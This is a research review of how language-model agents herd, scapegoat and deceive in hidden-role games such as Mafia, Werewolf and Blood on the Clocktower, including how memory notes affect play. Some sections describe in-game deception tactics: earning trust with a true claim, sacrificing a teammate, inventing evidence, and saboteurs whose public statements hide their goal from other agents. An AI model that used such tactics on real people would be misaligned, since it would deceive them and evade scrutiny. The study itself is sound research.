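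The clusters are only indirect evidence about scapegoating, because they show who agreed with whom rather than whom the groups removed. Labels also made the groups less likely to succeed. With 12 agents, labelled groups succeeded in Exclusion 0.61 times as often as unlabelled ones. Removing someone took about two thirds of the votes, so clusters could block one another. In Mafia, the player with the most votes goes out, so a large cluster could remove someone on its own, and players with a rare label would be the likely victims. That prediction still needs testing in a game with hidden roles.

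In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one such label, gender, in Werewolf. They ran 96 seven-player games with GLM-3, an older model, and balanced gender across the roles so that it carried no information about a player's role. At each point in a game, they swapped the genders of all the other players and asked the agent to decide again. After the swap, villagers, seers and guards (who protect a player at night) voted for the same player only about 44% of the time, and werewolves about 37%.

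These figures probably exaggerate the effect of gender. Zhang and colleagues treat 100% as the ideal score, which would be right only if GLM-3 always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The control runs in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* showed that votes can change even when the prompt does not. Swapping everyone's gender at once also can't show which gender attracts more votes. Neither gender does consistently worse in the other results. Werewolves killed women more often at night and guards protected men more often, but women won more often as werewolves, guards and seers.

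The agents' explanations are better evidence that gender sometimes mattered. One agent counted being female in a player's favour because "the Werewolves are male", apparently associating werewolves with men. This helped her, but the same reasoning would make an innocent man look more suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the gender labels with first names such as Kenneth and Judith. When they gave an agent a name of its own, more than half of its votes changed in every role. The same doubt about repeated answers applies here. Still, agents could infer gender from names, so deleting the label would not hide a player's gender.

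### How suspicion builds up

A player who attracts a few accusations by bad luck may remain a suspect for days. Stock and da Silva (2026), in *Cumulative suspicion and absorption dynamics in an agent-based Mafia game*, built a mathematical model of this with simple simulated players instead of language models. Each day, the program pairs up the living players at random, and each pair adds one unit of suspicion to someone:

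- Two town players accuse a random player outside their pair, who may be town or mafia.
- A pair that includes a mafia member accuses a random town player outside the pair.

(Detectives, whom some versions include, steer suspicion towards the mafia.) Suspicion never fades. At the end of the day, the group eliminates one player at random, with the probability for each player equal to

that player's accumulated suspicion ÷ the total suspicion of all living players

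Suppose 16 players form eight pairs on the first day, and Fay, a town player, happens to receive two of the eight units. Her risk of elimination is 2/8, or 25%, four times the average of 1/16. The group instead eliminates a player with one unit, and the mafia kill a player with none. The next day, the 14 remaining players add seven units to the seven left over. Fay can expect to receive about half a unit more, giving her 2.5 of the 14 units and an 18% risk. That is 2.5 times the average, so the first day's bad luck still raises her risk, but by less.

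Suspicion accumulates in this model, but new accusations don't depend on old ones. If players instead accused one another in proportion to the suspicion each already had, Fay could expect 2/7 of the seven new units, or two more. Her risk would be 4/14, or 29%, which is still four times the average, so the effect of early bad luck would no longer fade.

Language-model agents seem to fall somewhere between the two versions. When agents in Huang and Xiao's games spoke in turn, an opening accusation drew more mentions but a smaller share of votes than when they made statements simultaneously. Memory could also make suspicion last, since summaries like those Bailis and colleagues' agents write may include an accusation but omit the argument that disproved it. Researchers could measure this by comparing the second-day votes against innocent players who had the same record but faced different numbers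 of accusations on the first day.

The model also shows why tilt and win rates can miss the problem. In simulations with two mafia members among 512 players and no detectives, the probability that the group had eliminated both by an early round t grew roughly as t^2.03, close to the t^2 that Stock and da Silva derived for random votes. Lasting suspicion greatly changed individual players' risks but had almost no effect on how quickly the group found the mafia.

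In smaller groups, the mafia's accusations matter more. With three mafia among 16 players, under the rules above, the mafia receive 14% of the first day's suspicion, although they make up 19% of the players. The group's tilt that day is therefore −0.35, even though the town players accuse at random.

### Reasonable guesses from weak cues

Much of this behaviour could also come from agents doing their best with poor evidence. They have to vote for someone, and even a weak cue is better than none. The 11 wins by GPT-4.1's villagers in games without a Jester support this reading. A run of 250 Carrot-Parsnip games between copies of GPT-4o mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, also supports it. The players eliminated someone in 229 games and found the hidden opponent in 63 of them, or 28%, against a chance rate of 20%. The designer read transcripts and concluded that hidden opponents often gave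 themselves away by accusing others without good evidence.

This defence works best for suspicious behaviour, which differs between the two sides in an ordinary game. An unfamiliar style is more doubtful evidence. It identified the opponent perfectly in most of Grok's tournament games, but the players couldn't have known that, and in other line-ups it would not indicate a player's side. A randomly assigned gender can't be evidence of either side.

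Speaking first isn't evidence either, but voting for the first speaker could still make sense. Braverman and colleagues proved that a town with no information does best by voting together for a random target, and a first speaker chosen by lot could serve as that target. If the whole town always voted for that player, it would hit the mafia exactly at the chance rate. This would be hard on the first speaker but wouldn't lower the town's chances.

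Huang and Xiao's groups do not seem to have followed any such plan. They eliminated the first speaker somewhat more often than other players, but not every time, and speaking first raised the risk more for town players than for the mafia. On first days without notes from earlier games, they found fewer mafia members than random voting would have, while groups whose players spoke simultaneously found far more. Eliminating the first speaker in these games looks more like a mistake than a sensible way to break a tie.

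### Shuffled order and anonymous names

Drawing a new speaking order every day spreads the risk of going first across all players. If one player always opened the discussion among 16, that player's risk on the first day would be 10.4%, compared with 6.0% for everyone else. With a daily draw, everyone's risk averages 6.3%. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because a model that always spoke first would look like a worse player than it was. The draw doesn't make the group more accurate, however, because each day's vote is just as distorted as before.

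Huang and Xiao's draw is also less thorough than a full shuffle, because the players keep their places in the circle and most of them always speak directly before or after the same neighbours. If an agent tends to echo the previous speaker, the same pairs will keep influencing each other.

Carrot-Parsnip reshuffled the speaking order each round, but models still suspected players who had not yet spoken. An instruction worked because the designer had noticed this exact mistake. Having all players make their statements at the same time is a more general remedy, since nobody has to speak first or last.

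Hiding identities also helps, at least when agents learn them from a label. Del Giudice and colleagues found clusters in all 24 of their main experiments with visible family labels and in none of the 12 without. They recommend keeping model names out of the agents' prompts and in the controlling program, where researchers can use them for auditing. This approach has limits, since voters in *Agent Island* preferred models from their own company without seeing any company names.

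Another model could rewrite every statement in the same style before the players read it. The benefit is hard to judge, since simplifying one speaker's language had no clear effect on votes in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. Rewriting might also remove real clues, such as hesitation or a contradiction in a player's account of its own vote.

Player names should be neutral and reassigned for every game. In Mittal's main experiment, the Jester had the same name in every game of a given set-up. With GPT-4.1, the Jester's notes appeared to hurt slightly, with wins falling from seven to six out of ten. In the larger rerun, which assigned roles at random, the notes raised the Jester's win rate from 63% to 93%. Chance may explain part of the reversal, because the main experiment's samples were small, but fixed names make it impossible to tell whether players are reacting to a role or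 to a name.

Player numbers avoid the associations of first names. The list of players still needs shuffling at each vote, as in Bailis and colleagues' games, because a fixed order from Player 1 to Player 7 would always put the same two players at the ends.

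## How hidden opponents steer the group's vote

A harmless feature can make an innocent player a target by accident, but the mafia can also choose the target. They know who is innocent, so they can all vote for one town player while the town's own votes are split. They can suggest a suspect to the town or join a majority that has already formed. At night they can kill the players who correctly suspected them. The town can't coordinate in the same way because its members don't know who is on their side.

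### Two mafia votes among five

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are town, Fay and Gus are mafia, and nobody else is left. The town players have no evidence, so each votes for one of the other four at random. Fay and Gus both vote for Ana.

The three town ballots can fall in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely ways. In two of these, all three ballots name the same mafia member, who goes out. In another 14, two ballots name the same mafia member and the third does not name Ana, which leaves a tie at two votes each and a random draw. In the remaining 48, a town player goes out. The probability of hitting the mafia is therefore

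(2 + 14 × ½)/64 = 9/64, or 14%

The chance rate is 2/5, or 40%, so this town has a tilt of −1.40. None of its members copied anyone or misread any evidence. They did badly only because they split their votes while the mafia voted together.

Huang and Xiao's silent groups, whose agents could only vote, show a milder form of this. Their tilt was below zero in six of the nine compositions and never above zero. The lowest tilt was −0.84, with five mafia among 16 players, which multiplies the odds of a hit by 0.43. The town won 2.8% of those games, but would have won about 15% by voting blind. In groups of 16, each additional mafia member lowered the tilt by about 0.25 when agents were silent, but only by about 0.08 when they made simultaneous statements.

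Players voted simultaneously in the silent games too, so simultaneous voting alone does not protect a town. The mafia could still read the published votes from earlier days and concentrate their votes on a player who had already received some. Huang and Xiao name these published votes and the choice of night victims as the likely causes of the deficit, but they did not run the games that would separate the two.

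### Killing the players who were right

In Huang and Xiao's games, town players who had voted for a mafia member were 1.10 to 3.26 times as likely as other town players to die that night, across 31 sets of games. The ratio was clearly above 1 in 30 of those sets. In all nine compositions it was highest in the silent games, where players reveal only their ballots. These are associations, so they don't prove that the mafia chose victims by their votes. If the mafia did, each night would have left the town with less accurate voters.

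Such a habit would also give the town a clue. Suppose a fifth of the town voted for a mafia member, and these players die at twice the rate of the others. The probability that the victim was one of them is

(0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%

The dead player's last ballot is then a better guide than a random town ballot, which is right 20% of the time. But if the mafia expected the town to reason this way, it could frame an innocent player by killing someone who had voted to eliminate that player.

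Huang and Xiao also ran 26-player games with a detective, who learned one player's role each night. The town won 65% of these games and 61% of comparable games without a detective, a difference that could be due to chance. They calculated that the town should have won 77% with a detective whom everyone trusted. One obstacle was that detectives died the night after announcing their role on 40 of 46 occasions. In 120 games, no mafia member tried to counter a detective by claiming the same role, though newer models readily make such false claims.

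### The Demon who made a true accusation

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes two games of Blood on the Clocktower between teams of language models. The two games come from a project that ran 386 games to rank the models. In each game, one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. Players could speak in public or whisper to one another.

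In the first game, GPT-6 Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, who receives information about the evil team. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose ability helps the evil team even after he dies. Alex whispered to Harper to accuse him because he was "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper". The Undertaker is a good character who learns an executed player's real character, and so could confirm Harper's accusation.

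The plan worked as Alex had described. The good players executed him, and the real Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron, so Harper's information must have been genuine. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and killed good players night after night until evil won.

Almost everything the good players relied on was true. Alex was evil, and the Undertaker was honest. But they wrongly concluded that Alex's accuser was good because the accusation was true. A real Investigator can know that Alex is evil, but Alex's teammates know it too.

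A true accusation is stronger evidence that the accuser is good when evil players rarely sacrifice one another. Suppose the group thinks Harper is equally likely to be the Investigator or the Demon, and that a real Investigator would certainly have named an evil player. If Demons give up a teammate in one game out of ten, the accusation makes the odds 10 to 1 that Harper is the Investigator. If they do so in half of all games, the odds are only 2 to 1. The good players' reasoning would have worked well against the mafia in Huang and Xiao's silent games, who almost never voted for a partner.

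The Undertaker's report also gave a reason for doubt, because it identified Alex as the one kind of teammate that the evil team could lose with little harm. Each good player could have missed this without copying the others, by drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same public facts.

### The Saint's bargain

In the second game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. Harper was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. Harper was urging the others to execute Jules, who was the Demon, and the group was close to doing it.

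One of the evil players had the power to become the new Demon if Jules died, and she saw that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". So she joined the accusers instead of defending Jules, and proposed that the group execute Harper the next day if the game went on after Jules's execution. Harper called this a fair deal, and Jules used his last words to remind everyone of it.

Her case against Harper began with the rule that executing the Demon ends the game. If the game continued after Jules was executed, then Jules was not the Demon, and Harper had pushed the group into executing the wrong player. She reasoned that a player who did that must also be lying about being the Saint.

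The first step fails because a dead Demon can have a successor. Suppose the good players are 80% sure that Jules is the Demon, and think there is a one in three chance that someone would take over. The game then continues in two ways:

- Jules was the Demon and has a successor: 0.8 × ⅓ = 27%
- Jules was not the Demon: 20%

Even after seeing the game continue, they should still think there is a 27/47 (57%) chance that Jules was the Demon. A successor is also plausible, since Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, lists 137 such successions in 1,560 games between models. It also lists 71 executions of the Saint.

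The last step is weak too. If Jules had been innocent, Harper might simply have made an honest mistake, as good players often do.

The proposal is close to a method for scapegoating. It commits the group in advance to treating an event as proof against Harper, though the proposer knows the event will happen whether or not Harper is honest. Counting correct votes would make the proposer look like one of the town's better players rather than expose her, because she voted against Jules, the actual Demon.

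Patel picked both games because they were striking, so they show what current models can do in this game but not how often they do it.

### Deceiving, disclosing and detecting

When a town loses, the mafia may have lied well, an informed town player may have explained badly, or the other players may have failed to tell the two apart. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* separates these causes in a game with only three speakers. The mafioso kills one of two villagers, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The mafioso, the detective and the surviving villager then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective will normally vote against each other, so the villager decides the game.

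The study's log-odds formula uses scores for how well the mafioso deceives, the detective discloses and the villager detects. If the detective's score is 1 higher than the mafioso's, the formula predicts that a villager with a score of 1 loses 27% of games and one with a score of 2 loses 12%. A villager with a score of 0 is guessing and loses half. On combinations of models not used to fit the formula, its squared error was 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%.

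Ten models played 14,000 games, and skill in one role didn't guarantee skill in another. Villagers running on Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. As a detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed its information in the first round of 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B kept its role hidden throughout 69.9% of its games. All these models are now old, so the contrast between the roles matters more now than the ranking.

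In one game, the detective, Diana, said at once that she had investigated Bob and found that he was the mafioso. Bob called her claim "suspiciously convenient" but did not claim to be the detective himself. The villager, Alice, who ran on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote that she was leaning towards believing Diana, but then voted against her. Alice had no majority to follow, so a town can condemn its best-informed member without herding. Speaking order also mattered, with detectives winning 7.1 percentage points more often when they spoke last, after the mafioso's denial.

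In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues studied deception one statement at a time. For each of 7,230 statements in 100 games of Werewolf, the speaker recorded whether it was being honest, and all the other players judged the statement too. Werewolves made deceptive statements in only 31% of their turns. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73% of the time, but their judgements overall were only about 52% accurate.

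Players got better at spotting werewolves as the games went on. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of villagers and doctors settled at around 45%. That gap helps the town, but Agarwal and colleagues also report more false alarms against villagers. The low share of deceptive turns suggests that lie detection is a limited defence, and in the first Clocktower game the most damaging statement, the one about Alex, was true.

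### A saboteur on the town's side

The mafia's advantage comes partly from knowledge and partly from wanting the town to lose. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) varied one player's goal in Werewolf without changing its role. That player pursued its normal goal, its own survival, or a win for the other side. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a doctor. Four models played 30 games for every combination of role and goal.

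When every player had its normal goal, the village won about 71% of games. With Qwen 3.5 27B, a single villager whose goal was for the werewolves to win cut the village's win rate from 70% to 33%, despite having no special ability. Some of the drop comes from the change in team sizes, from six against two to something closer to five against three.

A seer on the wrong side did more damage, lowering the village's win rate by up to 57 percentage points. Fauchard and colleagues read the private reasoning most typical of these seers and found that they commonly reported true results first to earn trust, then invented evidence against innocent villagers. Harper had earned trust in the same way, with one true and checkable claim.

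Players who wanted only to survive also hurt the village, by 13.75 points on average, though few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Doctors running on Qwen protected themselves 38% of the time instead of 6%. A workshop paper on the same question, *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* (2026), reports that players with altered goals often achieved them, but in the larger study, players who put survival first did not survive significantly more often.

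The other players rarely noticed when the altered player wanted the other side to win. Their votes against it hardly changed, even though it voted very differently. Asking them from time to time whether someone might be pursuing a different goal didn't help much. Fauchard and colleagues also converted the private reasoning and public statements into numerical representations of their content. The reasoning formed separate groups according to the player's goal, but the statements largely overlapped. The statements may still have held clues, because this kind of comparison could miss one false claim in an otherwise ordinary message.

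Votes in these games were private, which hurt the village by hiding the clearest sign of sabotage.

Earlier work measured how much a trusted player influences the group, but not where that player leads it. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, had players elect a sheriff, who chose the direction of the speaking order and summed up the discussion. They introduced one measure of how reliable the other players judge the sheriff to be (Ratio) and another of how much the sheriff influences their votes (DC). Few of the models they tested could lead opinion.

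In Du and Zhang's Werewolf study, a werewolf who became sheriff would be most dangerous to the village if the other players trusted it and it strongly influenced their decisions. The agents sorted statements into likely truths and likely falsehoods by how much they trusted the speaker, so they would treat a trusted werewolf's accusations as likely true.

### Voting by rule

A town without evidence can protect itself by voting in a way the mafia can't steer. In the procedure of Braverman and colleagues, everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the sum determines the target. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Fay and Gus are numbered 1 to 5 and announce 3, 1, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 10, which leaves no remainder when divided by 5, so the target is player 1, Ana. If the remainder were 1, the target would be Ben, and so on.

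Braverman and colleagues suggest several ways to keep players from seeing each other's numbers before choosing their own. A moderator can collect all the numbers before showing any, or each player can first publish an encrypted number that it cannot change. A player who fails to reveal a number counts as having said 0. Hiding the numbers is easy with language-model agents because a program already passes on their messages.

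The target is mafia with probability 2/5. Ana, Ben and Carla all vote for the target, even if it is one of them, and their three votes outnumber Fay and Gus's two. The town now votes out a mafia member 40% of the time, up from 14% with scattered votes. It does better only because two coordinated votes no longer decide the outcome, not because it has learned anything new about the players.

*Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) proposes a voting rule for *The Traitors*, a television game with the same structure as Mafia. Everyone votes for the next surviving player in a fixed circle, so each player gets one vote and a random tie-break decides who is voted out. The players don't have to generate random numbers themselves. Knight fixes every vote because nobody can tell a random vote from a collusive one. Anyone who breaks the rule is easy to spot, and the others can vote that player out next.

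Suppose nine players remain and two of them are mafia. If Fay breaks the rule to add a second vote against a town player, that player is voted out and the mafia kill another at night. The five remaining town players then know that Fay is mafia and have enough votes to remove her.

With only five players, the threat of punishment doesn't deter the mafia. If Fay joins Gus in voting for Ana, Ana is voted out, and the mafia then kill another town player and outnumber the town before anyone can punish Fay. Following the rule would then never eliminate a mafia member, while scattered random votes do so 14% of the time. Knight therefore has the players return to random voting in the final rounds.

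Knight calculates that, for the line-ups used on television, the uninformed side is about four times as likely to beat three colluding traitors with the rule as with random voting. Against four traitors, it is between 62 and 84 times as likely to win, which is possible only because random voting wins less than 2% of those games. In a blog post, *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), Knight leaves open whether a player who proposed the rule could get the others to accept it.

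Both rules ignore evidence, so they suit some groups much better than others. Huang and Xiao's silent groups with five mafia among 16 players would have done much better if their votes had hit the mafia at the chance rate. Inexperienced groups with simultaneous statements would have done worse, because their first-day votes were far more accurate than chance.

The rules also make lopsided votes harder to interpret. A town that follows Braverman and colleagues' procedure puts all its votes on one player for reasons unrelated to guilt. This isn't herding as defined here, because agents with no evidence give up nothing by voting together, but it looks like herding or scapegoating from the vote count alone. In the five-player example, voting together nearly triples the town's chance of voting out the mafia.

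Huang and Xiao's turn-taking groups had no such procedure, and their landslide votes hit the mafia only about as often as random votes would. But their other votes did so even less often, so these groups were no less accurate when they agreed than when they were divided, and possibly more accurate.

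## What agents carry from one game to the next

Most of the agents in Huang and Xiao's Mafia games had played before. After every game, the program showed each agent the result, everyone's role and any part of the public record that the agent had missed after leaving the game. The agent then rewrote its private strategy notes, which it received in the next game along with a newly dealt role. Most groups repeated this sixty times. The notes were supposed to be 400 words long, but average lengths ranged from 430 to 1,054. Nobody scored the notes or kept only the best ones, so any improvement had to come from what the agents decided to write.

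Notes like these could help a group make fewer mistakes, for instance if agents learned that the first speaker is usually innocent. They could also carry bad advice from game to game.

### How the town lost its best clue

The town players' habit of claiming to be citizens, which exposed the mafia in the first games with simultaneous statements, collapsed in the second game in 21 of 23 series. The accuracy of the first vote fell with it:

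| Games in the series | Town players who claim | Mafia players who claim | First-day hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Second and third | 21% | 0.6% or less | 1.7 |
| Later | 13% | 0.6% or less | 1.2 |

Suppose a group has 13 town players and three mafia. At the first game's rates, about 1.2 town players and 2.1 mafia leave out the claim, so a player who leaves it out has a 64% chance (2.1/3.3) of being mafia. At the later rates, about 11.3 town players and all three mafia leave it out, so the chance falls to 21% (3/14.3), barely above the 19% for a player picked at random.

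The mafia did not cause this. They could have hidden by claiming to be citizens too, but they made that claim even less often than before. The claim became stronger evidence of innocence, since only four of the 935 players who made it in later games were mafia. But so few town players made it that the group could no longer find the mafia among those who didn't.

When statements were simultaneous, town players who claimed died the following night 1.37 times as often as expected. Keeping quiet may therefore help a town player live longer, but it deprives the town of a clue. The agents don't seem to have worked this out. Advice about claiming appeared early in only 9 of 56 series, and the median series first contained it at the nineteenth game. In second games, town players claimed only 18.8% of the time even when their notes didn't mention claims.

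### Blank notes against sixty games of experience

To measure the effect of the notes alone, Huang and Xiao stopped the learning and had groups play the same 40 role assignments with fixed notes or none. All these games had three mafia among 16 players and used simultaneous statements. Six sets of notes came from the sixtieth game of earlier series, three with simultaneous statements and three silent.

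Groups with blank notes behaved like the beginners. Their town players claimed 95% of the time, their first votes hit the mafia at 3.2 times the chance rate, and their tilt over whole games was 1.36. Groups with inherited notes did much worse:

| Source of the notes | Difference in tilt from blank notes | Difference from the second day on |
|---|---|---|
| Games with simultaneous statements | −1.37 (−1.97 to −0.83) | −1.37 (−2.02 to −0.79) |
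| Silent games | −1.25 (−1.85 to −0.73) | −1.02 (−1.68 to −0.45) |

A difference of −1.37 cancels the beginners' whole advantage over a blind vote. The second column shows that the lost first-day clue accounts for only part of the damage.

All six sets of notes scored below blank notes, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The exception, at −0.51 (−1.24 to 0.13), came from a family of groups labelled C. Family C's notes from games with simultaneous statements gave the agents a replacement cue, based on talk of a "framework", and the agents' first votes hit the mafia at 3.7 times the chance rate. So inherited notes can preserve a useful first-day signal, but only one of the six sets did.

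Because the role assignments and the discussion format were the same, the notes must have caused the difference, but it is less clear what about them was harmful. Every set of notes reduced claiming, to between 2% and 24%, even those from silent games. Agents who had never made a public statement can't have learned from experience that claiming was dangerous. Perhaps any long page of strategy advice makes a model less likely to open by plainly stating its role. Huang and Xiao don't rule this out, and a control group with equally long but irrelevant notes would test it. But the advice itself must have some effect, because town players whose notes recommended claiming did so 79% of the time.

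The test also gave notes to both sides. Each agent's notes covered what it had learned as mafia as well as town, so the tilt may have fallen partly because the mafia played better. The series with five mafia among 16 players fit this explanation. Towns in that series won 60% of the first 15 games but only 26% of all games, and agents in these groups had played mafia five times as often as agents in groups with a single mafia member. In Mittal's games, only the Jester had notes, and what it learned hurt the villagers. Their win rate fell from 28% to 3% when roles were shuffled.

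Giving notes to the town alone would separate the two explanations, though not perfectly. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) did something similar in seven-player Werewolf with an early version of GPT-3.5, letting only the village side use records of earlier games. The villagers won more often with records of 10 or 20 games, but records of 30 or 40 brought no clear further gain. The werewolves' behaviour also changed, even without records, presumably because the villagers were playing differently.

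Huang and Xiao's groups did not get steadily worse over sixty games. The agents kept rewriting about 89% of their notes after every game, but Huang and Xiao found no detectable change in results between the middle third of the games and the last third in any of 30 combinations of group composition and format.

### Lessons from luck

A single game is poor evidence about a strategy, because towns that vote blindly often win and accurate ones sometimes lose. An agent that changes its strategy after every defeat will often give up a good one.

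In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured this kind of error outside social games. Models chose between two tools whose success rates they could see in a log. In a previous run, the more reliable tool had failed by chance, and the model had written a lesson about it. New sessions of the same model, given the log and that lesson, picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

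Six of the 11 models were clearly misled, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, while any effect on the Claude and GPT models was smaller. Most of the effect appeared when the log didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably look like a sign of a fault. In Mafia, agents can be even less certain that defeats are independent, because a defeat might mean that the opponents have found a weakness.

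A different writing instruction reduced the rate to 3.1%. It was the same after success and failure, and it allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. Huang and Xiao could try the same in Mafia by letting agents leave their notes unchanged after a defeat.

Repeatedly rewriting notes can make an agent perform worse even when the experience behind them is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 19 visual puzzles to GPT-5.4, which could solve them all without notes. The model then updated a set of lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. Rewriting might explain some of the damage in Mafia, but not the loss of the role claims, because the agents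 had written notes only once before that happened.

Raw records worked better than lessons in several of these experiments, which suggests letting agents keep some old transcripts. Agents could also keep the lessons with the records behind them attached, so that they can check whether a lesson fits. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that this beat lessons alone on five sets of tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing each lesson on other cases before storing it, after finding that broad lessons did more harm outside their original setting than specific ones. One very broad lesson is "Analysts get killed", a warning that spread from 28% to 73% of the notes in Huang and Xiao's groups with simultaneous statements. Accurate voters were indeed more likely to die at night, but if everyone responds by keeping quiet, the town has less information to vote on.

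Experience can also help more when agents get feedback on their judgement and not just on the result. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small models directly instead of giving them notes. When the models were rewarded only for winning, the success rate in Werewolf rose as high as 88% during training but ended at 38%. When the reward was for identifying the werewolves from a transcript, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 46% to 65%. The work is preliminary, and one of its other curves is a placeholder for an unfinished run. Agents that write notes could use the same kind of feedback, since those that see all the roles after a game can check each of their votes.

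### Reputations in repeated Avalon

Besides general advice, agents that meet the same players again can remember who deceived them. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of Avalon in a row. The agents kept their names, but the program dealt new roles each game, always three good and two evil. After each game it revealed the roles, and every agent wrote a short assessment of itself and an observation about each of the others. In later games, each agent saw its last three self-assessments and all its observations about the other players.

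The agents used these memories to justify their positions, referring to earlier games in 105 places. Bob, for example, preferred to start with Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly at first. Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the observations from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana received the most, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana were on approved mission teams 150 times, 46% more than Bob and Eve, who were on them 103 times. Excluding the times leaders chose themselves, the difference was 38%.

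The descriptions also depended strongly on the player's role. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times in games where he was good and never when he was evil. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve. Ellawela takes this as a sign that agents recognise how each player behaves in each role. But the agents already knew the roles when they wrote, and may have called players straightforward only because they had turned out to be good. Asking for the descriptions before the roles were revealed would show whether the agents had noticed a difference in behaviour.

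The effect of hindsight also casts doubt on the reputations. If agents praise players mainly for games in which those players were on the good side, a player who happens to be on that side more often in the first 20 games will collect more praise. Alice's lead could therefore be partly due to chance role assignments, which don't predict her next role. All five agents also ran on the same model with the same instructions, so they had little reason to differ in character, except through their names and their notes about themselves.

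Names alone probably don't explain the pattern. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* found only small differences between names over 14,000 games. Players called Bob won 56.0% of the time and players called Diana won 53.8%, although Diana had the better reputation in Avalon.

Ellawela doesn't report whether the trusted players were on the good side in the games where the others trusted them, so we can't tell whether reputation made the teams better or worse. In a separate comparison across groups of five to ten players, evil won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. Memory may have helped the good side, contrary to the result with inherited notes in Mafia, but the difference could easily be chance.

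Some agents warned against relying on reputation. In the 35th game, Bob said that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was evil this time.

### When a reputation is evidence

When a program deals the roles at random, a player's past roles are no evidence of their current one. A player who was mafia in the last two games is just as likely as anyone else to be mafia now. A group that votes for that player because of those games is scapegoating them, even if it remembers the games accurately.

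A player's behaviour can be evidence of their role if it varies with that role. Suppose players write formally 60% of the time as mafia and 20% as town. In a group with three mafia among 16 players, formal writing then raises the probability that a player is mafia from 19% to 41%. But if the others remember that Gus writes formally in every game, whatever his role, his style is no evidence of his role, and the probability that he is mafia stays at 19%. If Gus is town, his reputation protects him, whereas strangers might have made him a scapegoat.

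A bad reputation could also sustain itself. If the group eliminates Gus on the first day whenever he is a suspect, it sees little of how he plays as town. It will then remember him mostly from games in which he was mafia and survived longer. Revealing his role after each wrongful elimination should correct the group's opinion, but only if the agents record their own mistake as well as his suspicious behaviour. Suspicion that builds up within one game is different because his role stays the same.

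In other kinds of games, bad experiences can keep affecting how agents play. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with the same partners or exploit them. Seeing more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In one game about trust, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 10% when it saw the last 80. Replacing the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation restored much of the cooperation, so the content of the memory mattered, not only its length. However, a partner's past conduct is real evidence in those games, because the partner doesn't get a new role.

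No experiment has yet shown that language-model agents carry a grudge against an innocent player from one hidden-role game to the next. Ellawela's agents chose teams and eliminated nobody, and Huang and Xiao's program reassigned both seats and roles, which probably left little room for personal reputations. A test would be fairly simple in Mafia with fixed names. Because the roles are random, researchers could compare how often the group eliminates town players who were mafia in the previous game with how often it eliminates those who weren't. Any lasting difference would be an effect of the past role. Researchers could also swap two players' names in everyone's notes and replay the game with the same roles, to see whether the votes follow the reputation.

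Giving every player a new name for each game would prevent such grudges, but it would also stop the group from learning that Gus always writes that way.

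## Comparing herding and scapegoating across models

Almost every player in Huang and Xiao's Mafia games ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so their results don't show whether other models copy claims or vote out first speakers as often. Several benchmarks compare models in social deduction and similar voting games, but most rank models by wins, and a model can win often even if its teams herd.

### Five benchmarks

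In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models play Werewolf on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Foaster runs another Werewolf benchmark, and Patel ranked models at Blood on the Clocktower. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* used a much shorter game in which three of four players receive the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Murphy's *Agent Island* has no secret roles.

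| Benchmark | Players in each game | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Eight, from a mix of models | 8 models, 31,472 games | Gemini 3 Pro Preview first, GPT-5 mini last |
| Foaster | Six, each side running on one model | 7 models at first, 10 games per pair | GPT-5 first, GPT-OSS last |
| Patel | Each side running on one model | 386 games | GPT-6 Astra first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 |
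| Fu | Four | 9 models, 90,720 games | Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games |
| Murphy | Seven, all running on different models | 49 models, 999 games | GPT-5.5 first, well ahead of GPT-5.2 |

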